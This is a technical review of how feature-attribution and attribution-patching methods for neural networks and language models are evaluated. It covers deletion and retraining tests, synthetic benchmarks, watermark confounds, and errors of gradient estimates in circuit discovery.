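Agarwal and colleagues tested their theorem that SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected scores. They used a simulated data set with two features and two real data sets. One real set covered 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features and was used to predict bankruptcy, and the other covered 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features. They trained a small network with ten units per hidden layer on each data set. Both methods used noise with a variance of 1, which equals the variance of the features in the real data. The sum of absolute differences between the two methods' scores shrank as the number of samples grew, and the methods agreed from about 100 samples.

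One hundred model runs is far fewer than the paper's bounds require, but the test was easy because a linear fit with 15 features needs only 16 runs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and C-LIME would need more runs than that just to determine its weights.

On the bankruptcy data, both methods converged faster when the noise was smaller. This is probably because a smooth network is almost linear over a small region, so a regression needs few samples and SmoothGrad averages nearly identical gradients. Convergence was slower for a less accurate network trained for 16 epochs instead of 60.

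Agarwal and colleagues also compared each input's explanation with those of ten slightly altered copies. The largest difference approached zero for both methods as the number of samples grew. For SmoothGrad, it levelled off sooner, at about 200 samples, and closer to zero.

Han and colleagues checked their framework by comparing seven methods from Captum, Meta's attribution library, with versions built from the framework's neighbourhoods and losses. They explained 100 random test inputs, using World Health Organization data on life expectancy (20 features) and records of home-equity credit applications (24 features). For a network with three hidden layers trained on the life-expectancy data, each Captum method was closest to its counterpart in the framework. The framework's SmoothGrad approached saliency as the noise shrank, and its Integrated Gradients approached Gradient × Input as the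 random multiplier approached 1.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The life-expectancy networks had test errors only 16 to 17 per cent below that of linear regression, so they may have been close to linear. On a linear model, even a wrong formula can give matching results. For instance, giving each feature its own random multiplier reproduces Integrated Gradients on a linear model, but not in the running example.

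Han and colleagues then explained the linear regression itself. SmoothGrad and saliency returned its weights, and the other five methods returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. Logistic regression on the credit data gave similar results. Since these equalities follow from algebra, the experiment mostly confirms that the software implements the formulas correctly.

### Early comparisons

On most nonlinear models, no method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random subsets of n features and set the features in each subset to zero. They calculated the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of the removed features' scores. They varied n from 1 to about 80 per cent of the features and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per data set. The models classified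 handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

Occlusion did best on small sets. It had to do best at n = 1, because its scores are the drops in output. Its correlation fell steadily as n grew, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large sets. A network with sigmoid activations showed the same pattern on a picture of the digit zero. Removing pixels in the order of occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients' ranking had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that each pixel in the middle of the digit matters little while its neighbours are intact, but removing several together lowers the score.

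DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave very similar results on most networks. The exception was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on which DeepLIFT failed. An LSTM's gates multiply activations together, and DeepLIFT loses completeness on such products. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and their correlations were close to the maximum for almost every n, because each word contributed to the output almost independently. On the much larger Inception V3 image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a pixel's effect wrong.

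Correlation doesn't account for the size of the scores. In the running example, removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 4, and removing x₂ alone lowers it by 5. The Shapley values (2, 3) correlate perfectly with these drops, although each is 2 less than the corresponding drop.

In 2022, Han and colleagues reported a test in which the best-performing methods depended on how the features were altered. They either set the features that each method scored lowest to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. If a method ranks features well, these changes should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and saliency did best when noise was added. Han and colleagues found the same pattern on both data sets and when they altered the highest-scoring features instead.

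In the investor example from the first section, setting the first investment to zero lowers the final capital more than setting the second to zero, but changing the second by 100 dollars affects the final capital more than changing the first by the same amount. Tests that set inputs to zero therefore favour rankings by contribution, while tests that add small noise favour rankings by sensitivity.

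### Why deletion tests are circular

In a deletion test, the experimenter replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how quickly the output falls. If the replacement is zero, the first drop equals the occlusion score of the first feature removed, so no ranking can produce a larger first drop than occlusion's. In the running example, removing x₂ first lowers the output from 5 to 0, while removing x₁ first lowers it to 1. The test therefore favours occlusion (4, 5) and the Shapley value (2, 3), which rank x₂ first, over Integrated Gradients (8/3, 7/3).

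This is not evidence that the Shapley value divides the 5 units better. The two methods differ only because of inputs whose features are partly present, and a deletion test never runs the model on those inputs.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the problem already exists for linear models. When the test replaces features with zero, the best possible rankings come from Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks. When it adds uniform noise to the features instead, the best rankings come from saliency and SmoothGrad. The noise result holds only if the test measures the size of the output change regardless of sign, because noise between 0 and 1 raises the output when a feature has a positive weight.

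They then ran deletion tests on a ResNet50 image classifier with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement for the deleted pixels, which could be a constant colour, random noise, shuffled pixels or a filtered version of the image. Someone could therefore look for a replacement that put a preferred method first.

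An insertion test works in reverse, starting from a blank image and adding the highest-scoring pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings were much more stable, but this was because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, and the methods that did well were those that made the image resemble the training data fastest. In deletion tests, about 80 per cent of the score came from images that still resembled the training data.

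None of the usual replacements both removed information and avoided producing strange images. Even a blank image is not neutral, because the network confidently assigned most of the completely replaced images to some class. One alternative is to optimise an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This improves the trade-off but ties the test to one model.

The same circularity affects language models. Value Zeroing scores a word by the effect of setting its features to zero. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), this method should in theory set the upper bound for scores on deletion and insertion tests that measure the change in a prediction's probability. The paper instead removes 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and records whether the predicted class changes, which should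 reduce Value Zeroing's advantage.

Scoring features by their individual removal does not guarantee the best result, even on a matching test. Suppose a model outputs 10 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 1 if x₃ is present. With all three present, the output is 11 and the occlusion scores are (0, 0, 1). Following these scores, removing x₃, then x₁, then x₂ gives outputs of 10, 10 and 0. Removing x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order gives 11, 1 and 0, which is a much lower average. Occlusion scores guarantee the lowest output only for the first removal.

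### Retraining after deletion

One way to avoid strange inputs is to retrain the model after each deletion, so that it learns from data with the same gaps. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 as ROAR (Remove And Retrain). In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) left ROAR out of their benchmark because the retrained model can base its predictions on different parts of the image. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. They instead limited their deletion test to 15 per cent of the pixels, to keep the images closer to the originals.

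A duplicated feature shows their objection. If a model uses only x₁ and ignores x₂, an exact copy of x₁, the correct scores for that model give all the credit to x₁. But deleting x₁ and retraining leaves the accuracy unchanged, because the new model uses x₂, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible result. ROAR is better suited to finding which features a data set needs than to checking an explanation of one trained model.

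Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran ROAR on census data about incomes and on records of credit card clients. With up to half of the features removed, average accuracy across the five methods tested was between 78.8 and 80.1 per cent on the income data and between 74.9 and 76.7 per cent on the credit data. On the income data, removing the top 5 to 10 per cent of features raised accuracy from 81.5 to about 82 per cent for four of the methods, and Katakam suggests that the retrained models switched to correlated features. The credit test could not have revealed much, because the original network was right 77.4 per cent of the time, and always predicting "no default" would have been right for about 78 per cent of the clients.

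### Benchmarks with known formulas

Researchers who generate their own data know which features matter. Katakam's main benchmark uses synthetic data with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score that depends on a few features, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. On the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features. The sparse task uses formulas such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task uses formulas such as x₀·x₁ + x₂. For each task, Katakam trained a network on 4,000 examples and explained its correct predictions on the other 1,000, then repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

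The methods include Katakam's own, AGOP-IxG. It works like Gradient × Input, but first multiplies the gradient by a matrix computed from gradients on the training data. This multiplication suppresses directions in which the model's output rarely changes. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the intended scores (higher is better) and the share of its total score that went to irrelevant features (lower is better).

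| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: irrelevant share | Sparse: correlation | Sparse: irrelevant share | Interaction: correlation | Interaction: irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
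| Gradient × Input | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

LIME did well when the formula was linear but badly otherwise. SHAP beat Integrated Gradients on all three tasks but took about 33 seconds to explain the test set, compared with 2 seconds for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.1 seconds for AGOP-IxG.

The correlations look low partly because of how the benchmark calculates them. On the linear task, the 15 irrelevant features all tie at zero in the intended scores. A method that gives every feature a different score can't reach a correlation above 0.76, even if it ranks the five relevant features perfectly. This maximum is lower on the other tasks, where each class score uses only two to four features. On the sparse task, the results for AGOP-IxG and SHAP may be close to the best possible.

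A more serious problem is that the intended scores on the nonlinear tasks are themselves Gradient × Input scores, computed from the true formula. For x₀·x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1, 0.9), with every feature averaging zero, the intended scores are 1, 1 and 0.9, while the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The benchmark would therefore mark the exact Shapley values of the true formula as wrong, because they rank x₂ first and the intended scores rank it last of the three. The right ranking depends on how one divides the joint effect of x₀ and x₁, and the methods divide it differently.

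The linear task avoids this problem, since contribution methods all agree on a linear function. But its labels depend only on the differences between the class scores. A feature with the same weight in all three classes never affects a label, so the network can predict the labels without it, yet the intended scores still give it credit.

Gradient × Input also did poorly on the nonlinear tasks, even though the benchmark computes the intended scores with the same formula. The benchmark uses the gradient of the true function, while the method uses the gradient of the trained network. A poor result can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the network learned a different function. The share of attribution given to irrelevant features is easier to interpret, but a trained network may respond to those features too, in which case a correct explanation should give them some credit.

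### Benchmarks with hand-built models

Setting the network's weights by hand removes the uncertainty about what it learned. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small networks of this kind as unit tests, which in software engineering check one behaviour at a time. It calculates the correct scores relative to a baseline, because most of the methods it tests also use one. A method with a different baseline would measure a different quantity.

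*WOMBAT* (2026) applies the idea to molecules. Its models detect particular groups of atoms, and the benchmark checks whether an explanation ranks the atoms in the group above all others. The check doesn't require deciding how to divide credit within the group, so it favors neither the Shapley value nor Integrated Gradients.

Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, saliency and a sampling version of SHAP clearly beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two perturbation methods designed for graph neural networks. On most groups of atoms, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did no better than random scores. SHAP sampling also works by perturbation, so the result doesn't show that gradient methods beat perturbation methods in general. On molecules without the target group, every method except PGExplainer did perfectly.

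Integrated Gradients still made mistakes. In one molecule, it gave a carbon atom outside the target group a higher score than the NH₂ group inside it. *WOMBAT* calls this unfaithful to the model. However, Integrated Gradients gives zero to any feature whose derivative is zero everywhere on the path from the baseline to the molecule, so this carbon atom must affect the model's output somewhere on that path. The intermediate points on the path don't represent molecules, so a hand-built model can respond to irrelevant atoms there even if it is right about every real molecule.

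### Watermarks and brightness in photographs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods can show that a network relies on a misleading clue. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, in three settings. In the confounded setting, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of each, and in the third setting there were no watermarks. They trained 25 networks per setting, with five random starting points for each of five divisions of the data.

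The networks from the confounded setting relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of scoring a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks from the balanced setting had an AUROC of about 0.89 on all the test sets.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average score of pixels in the watermark area by the average over the whole image. They tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages over several baselines), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older method that passes only positive signals back through the network. In all three settings, the ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network came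 from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2 to 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

They conclude that visual salience drives the scores much more than what the network has learned. But part of this effect follows from the formulas. With a black baseline coded as zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient term by the pixel value, as ε-LRP does on ReLU networks. Brightening a pixel increases this factor.

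A further experiment by Clark and colleagues supports this explanation. They reversed the colour encoding so that zero meant white, and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as before. For ε-LRP and Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered the scores in its area. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal in the confounded and balanced settings but no clear change in the setting without watermarks. Reversing the encoding changes a zero baseline from black to white, and a bright watermark is far from black but close to white. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still gave the watermark high scores, so these methods may respond more to edges than to brightness.

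In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For every method except deconvolution, the lightness channel's share of the score rose with the image's brightness. This happened whether or not brightness had been a clue to the class during training.

Two details complicate the conclusion about watermarks. Networks trained without watermarks had a lower AUROC when one appeared at test time, falling from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images. The watermark affected their outputs, so a correct explanation should assign it some attribution. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values before averaging, so two pixels with scores of 5 and −5 count as much as two pixels with scores of 5 each, although the first pair sums to zero. Signed sums over the watermark might have separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones better.

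Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against engineers' common practice of concluding that a network has learned a shortcut when an unsigned heat map highlights a watermark. The maps in this experiment highlighted the watermark about as strongly whether or not it was a useful clue for the network.

### Different winners on different metrics

Gevaert and colleagues compared many methods on eight image data sets with about a dozen metrics. The metrics did not agree, which suggests that they measure different properties. Results on one data set also did not necessarily hold on another. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines to approximate Shapley values, did not always beat plain DeepLIFT, which takes less computation. Some methods did well where others did badly, so Gevaert and colleagues suggest combining them may be useful. They also proposed a version of Sensitivity-n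 that removes whole segments of an image instead of scattered pixels, and found that it gave clearer results on large images.

The more recent *Playing the Network Backward* shows how large these differences can be. It tuned every adjustable method on 50 validation images, trying 2,021 configurations in total, and then tested the best ones on 565 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. The table shows some of the results for a vision transformer. The routing method is the paper's own modification of αβ-LRP.

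| Method | Share of score inside the object | Top pixel on the object | Output score as pixels are removed (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| Routing method | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

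The routing method placed the largest share of its score inside the object, KernelSHAP most often put its top pixel there, and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, did best when pixels were removed. KernelSHAP's lead depends on how the test treats ties. KernelSHAP divides the image into 80 patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so the test counts a success if any part of the top patch touches the object. When one pixel was drawn at random from that patch instead, KernelSHAP fell behind a slower version of the routing method.

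The first two columns measure agreement with a person's outline of the object, but a network can also use the background. The paper acknowledges that concentrating the score more sharply can remove evidence that the network used. It also used these localisation measures to choose each method's configuration for the table. Tuning the routing method for pixel removal instead improved its result from 7.48 to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's 6.43.

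The paper also replaced the network's weights with random ones. On the vision transformer, the maps from standard αβ-LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after every layer had been randomized, the highest of any method tested. Much of each map must therefore come from the image and the architecture, which fits the findings of Clark and colleagues.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

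The common form suggests what to keep the same when comparing methods, starting with the baseline. Picard and colleagues changed the replacement values used in the test but not the explanations, so a method that explained the output relative to a black baseline could be tested with noise. Their experiment shows that the rankings are fragile, but not whether the methods would still differ if each used the test's baseline. Katakam handled this better by standardising the features, which makes zero and the average the same baseline. However, SHAP and LIME still used random samples, while the other methods used a single reference point.

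Comparisons of perturbation methods also need to use the same removal rule and units of removal for every method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which benchmarks perturbation choices for detecting floods in radar images, notes that occlusion maps change with the occlusion settings. Comparing KernelSHAP on 80 patches with a gradient on 50,176 pixels tests the effect of unit size as well as the method.

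The choice of output affects the scores because a probability near 1 changes little even when the log-odds change a lot. Suppose two features each add 3 to the log-odds of a class, starting from even odds. In log-odds, occlusion gives each feature 3, and the scores sum to the full 6. In probability, removing one feature lowers the output only from 0.998 to 0.953, so each gets about 0.045, although removing both lowers it by almost 0.5. Gevaert and colleagues avoid this by explaining the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. In Katakam's benchmark, the gradient methods also explained these scores, but LIME's standard software expects probabilities from a classifier. If Katakam used it that way, LIME was at a disadvantage, since the networks were about 98 per cent confident on average.

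Finally, the scores need a common scale, because comparing saliency directly with Integrated Gradients confuses a difference in units with a difference in quality. Han and colleagues handled this well in their test on linear models by comparing every method with both the weights and the weights times the inputs. Taking absolute values, as Clark and colleagues and Katakam did, puts all methods in the same form but discards whether each effect is positive or negative.

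Of these studies, Ancona and colleagues came closest to holding everything but the method fixed. They used zero as the baseline for every method and for the test, explained the same output throughout, removed the same units, and measured correlation, which ignores scale. Their comparison is therefore fair, but only for features set to zero.

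## Tests of gradients as substitutes for interventions inside language models

The same formulas that score a model's inputs can score its intermediate activations, and researchers use them to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. These scores have an agreed standard of correctness because each one estimates the effect of a specific intervention, which researchers can carry out to measure the error.

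### Activation patching and attribution patching

Most language models are transformers, which build up a prediction in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier words, and a block of neurons called an MLP. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Activation patching tests one component by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation on a different prompt, then running the rest of the model as usual.

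Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The output to explain is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer "Mary", and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If the clean run is the input and the corrupted run is the baseline, the necessity test is occlusion, and the sufficiency test adds one feature alone to the baseline. A component can have an effect in one test and none in the other. In the running example, x₂ + x₁²·x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), occlusion gives effects of (4, 5) and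 adding each feature alone gives (0, 1), so the effect of x₁ is 4 in the first test and 0 in the second.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. Let M(a) be the output as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes to a. By Taylor's theorem,

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the gradient times the difference in activation. This is Gradient × Input with the other prompt's activation as the baseline, so it makes the same errors, such as the score of 8 instead of 4 for x₁ in the running example.

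Activation patching needs one forward pass for every component on every prompt, while attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. Patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes with activation patching and the equivalent of about four with attribution patching, so Nanda estimates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster for this task.

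### Early tests and two causes of failure

Nanda compared gradient-based estimates of patching effects with the effects of actual patches on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were accurate for attention heads and most layer outputs but inaccurate for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. Nanda recommended using the estimates to generate hypotheses to check with actual patches.

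In AtP\*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied cases where the gradient estimate misses an important component. One cause is saturated attention. When only one attention score z changes, the attention weight follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is almost flat at large z. If a patch moves z from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but using the slope at z = 6 gives an estimated fall of only 0.015. Gradient × Input fails in the same way on 1 − ReLU(1 − x). They correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

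The other cause is cancellation. A component's direct effect on the output can be largely offset by its indirect effect through later layers, so a small error in either estimate can greatly distort the total. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the indirect effect by 10 per cent gives 0.01. The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a case that Kramár and colleagues highlight, GradDrop recovered three neurons that the original estimate had missed. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another explanation, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

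The AtP* paper tested its combined method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to check candidates. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than all the alternatives that patch components one at a time or in groups, and the corrections usually reduced the number further. The attention correction accounted for most of the gain on a factual prompt about Barcelona. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt.

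### Errors in newer and larger models

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measure the error of attribution patching for 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also add the second-order term ½·δᵀHδ to the estimate. In the running example, this term reduces the estimated drop for x₁ from 8 to the correct 4. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and apply the correction at each one.

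The table shows some of their results for attention heads. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a fact, and the corrupted prompt has one random token.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten points |
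|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

Integrated Gradients here varies one head at a time and holds the other inputs to the calculation fixed. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the larger models.

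The remaining errors of 40 to 57 per cent on the factual tasks are suspicious. For a single head, Integrated Gradients is the integral form of occlusion, so its result must approach the true patching effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia's IOI task, the error rose from 17.3 per cent with 10 points to 18.5 per cent with 35. Unless the output changes very abruptly somewhere on the line, most of the remaining error cannot come from the approximation. A better explanation would be that the gradient methods estimate a different patch from the one used in the experiment.

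In Zhang and Wang's tests on neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent when they patched a neuron before its activation function and 4.3 per cent when they patched it afterwards. Both patches have the same effect on the rest of the network, which suggests that most of the error comes from the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang instead attribute most of the error to nonlinearities elsewhere in the network.

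They also report that correcting for the activation function's curvature made the estimates far worse. But the correction they describe, ½·f″(z)·δ², omits the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation, which the chain rule requires. The test therefore does not rule out that a correct local correction would improve the estimates.

One extra backward pass does not always correct every component at once, because a single product of H with the patches for all components includes their interactions. In the running example, this product would reduce the estimated drops from (8, 5) to (0, 1), but the true drops are (4, 5). Correcting each component separately gives the true drops here but takes more computation.

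Even with these problems, the correction can recover important components. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, but attribution patching estimated its effect as 0.17 instead of 0.77 and so ranked it 27th. The second-order estimate was 0.40, which moved the head up to 12th. Zhang and Wang flag such heads using the ratio of the second-order term's size to the first-order estimate's size. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

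Large patches are also a problem for attribution patching in other types of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) patched whole layers in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the estimated and true effects was only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any change, but the true effect was negative.

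### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

Another approach measures some of the errors and uses them to correct the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that many neurons' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of neurons and adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every neuron it does not patch. It uses the rest of its 256 real patches per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates.

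Compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24 per cent on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent on Qwen3-32B across IOI, factual completion and subject–verb agreement tasks. The sample has to be representative. When the median error was taken from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

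The benefit of Guided-AP depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. On Gemma's IOI task, checking the largest estimates required 2,416 patches per layer to bring the total error below 1 per cent of the total true effect, and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, 32 patches were enough, so checking alone was faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP stopped at an error of 1.2 per cent, above the target.

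Errors can also recur across prompts. In two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in attention heads' estimated average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent. The same procedure increased the error on indirect object identification (IOI) by 52 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang, Zheng and Wang attribute this increase to bias in choosing which heads to measure.

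### From single components to circuits

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of connected components that reproduces a behaviour. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the linear estimate to edges, the connections between components, and removed the edges with the lowest scores. They reported that this method found better circuits than earlier automated methods and needed only two forward passes and one backward pass.

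A later variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes it as a more accurate approximation to activation patching and credits it to Hanna and colleagues (2024). Zhang and Wang point out that EAP-IG measures something different from activation patching, because all the activations change together, as features do in Integrated Gradients but not in occlusion. Using more points along this joint path therefore does not necessarily bring the scores closer to the true patching effects.

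Scores from the joint path could still give better circuits, since building a circuit removes many edges at once. Zhang and Wang compared the methods on a benchmark that builds circuits of several sizes from the top-scoring edges. Recovery measures how much of the model's performance the circuit restores (higher is better), and deviation measures how much the circuit's behaviour differs from the model's (lower is better). The second-order method uses five steps and moves one edge at a time.

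| Model and task | Recovery: plain gradient | Recovery: EAP-IG | Recovery: second-order | Deviation: plain gradient | Deviation: EAP-IG | Deviation: second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
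| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

EAP-IG had better recovery than the plain gradient in all six settings, but worse deviation in the three with Gemma. The second-order method beat EAP-IG and the plain gradient on both measures in five of the six settings. Accurate estimates of isolated effects were therefore usually more useful than joint-path scores, even though the test removes edges together.

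Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass but changes how gradients are computed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the RelP score as the usual product of activation difference and gradient, with the gradient computed by rules like those of layer-wise relevance propagation. The model's outputs stay the same, so RelP applies the modified chain rule from input attribution to components.

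### Sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers can patch or remove them in the same way.

Attribution patching is very accurate for individual features of this kind. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on IOI, and the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher. Adding the second-order term removed more than 80 per cent of the small remaining error. Each feature is only a small part of the residual stream, so patching one changes the stream only slightly and the linear approximation is accurate.

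*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports much weaker results for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. Using film reviews, GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict a review's sentiment from the features. They applied the attribution methods to the probes. To measure causal effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

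For a probe with one hidden layer, the rankings of 116 features by SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the causal effects were only 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients and 0.20 (not significant) for Gradient × Input. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace causal tests.

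That conclusion is sound, but the experiment is a poor test of the methods because it judges explanations of the probe by the effects of interventions on GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review without affecting GPT-2's choice between the two words, so a correct explanation of the probe could fail the test.

In the linear probe, all three methods give identical scores, which fail to predict direction for a simpler reason. Each feature's score, averaged over the reviews, is its weight times the difference between its average activation in those reviews and in the baseline sample. Both samples were drawn at random from the same data set, so the expected difference is zero and the sign of the average score is mostly chance. The scores' near-zero correlation with the direction of the effects (−0.05) is therefore unsurprising. The probe's weights, which do not depend on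 that difference, had a correlation of 0.41.

The same problem affects the comparison between single reviews and averages. SHAP scores for single reviews predicted the direction of effects better than average scores did, which Xie and Al-Moubayed take as evidence that averaging destroys information. At least for the linear probe, averaging scores computed against a baseline from the same data was bound to remove most of the sign information. Single-review scores predicted the size of effects no better than average scores once the comparison included only active features.

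Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to add or remove a known source of sentiment, then checked whether the scores identified the features whose activations had changed. Single-review SHAP scores identified them with an AUROC of 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. One likely reason is that a feature absent from the edited sentence gets the same score whether the edit removed it or it was never there. Scoring the difference between the original and edited sentences would avoid this problem.

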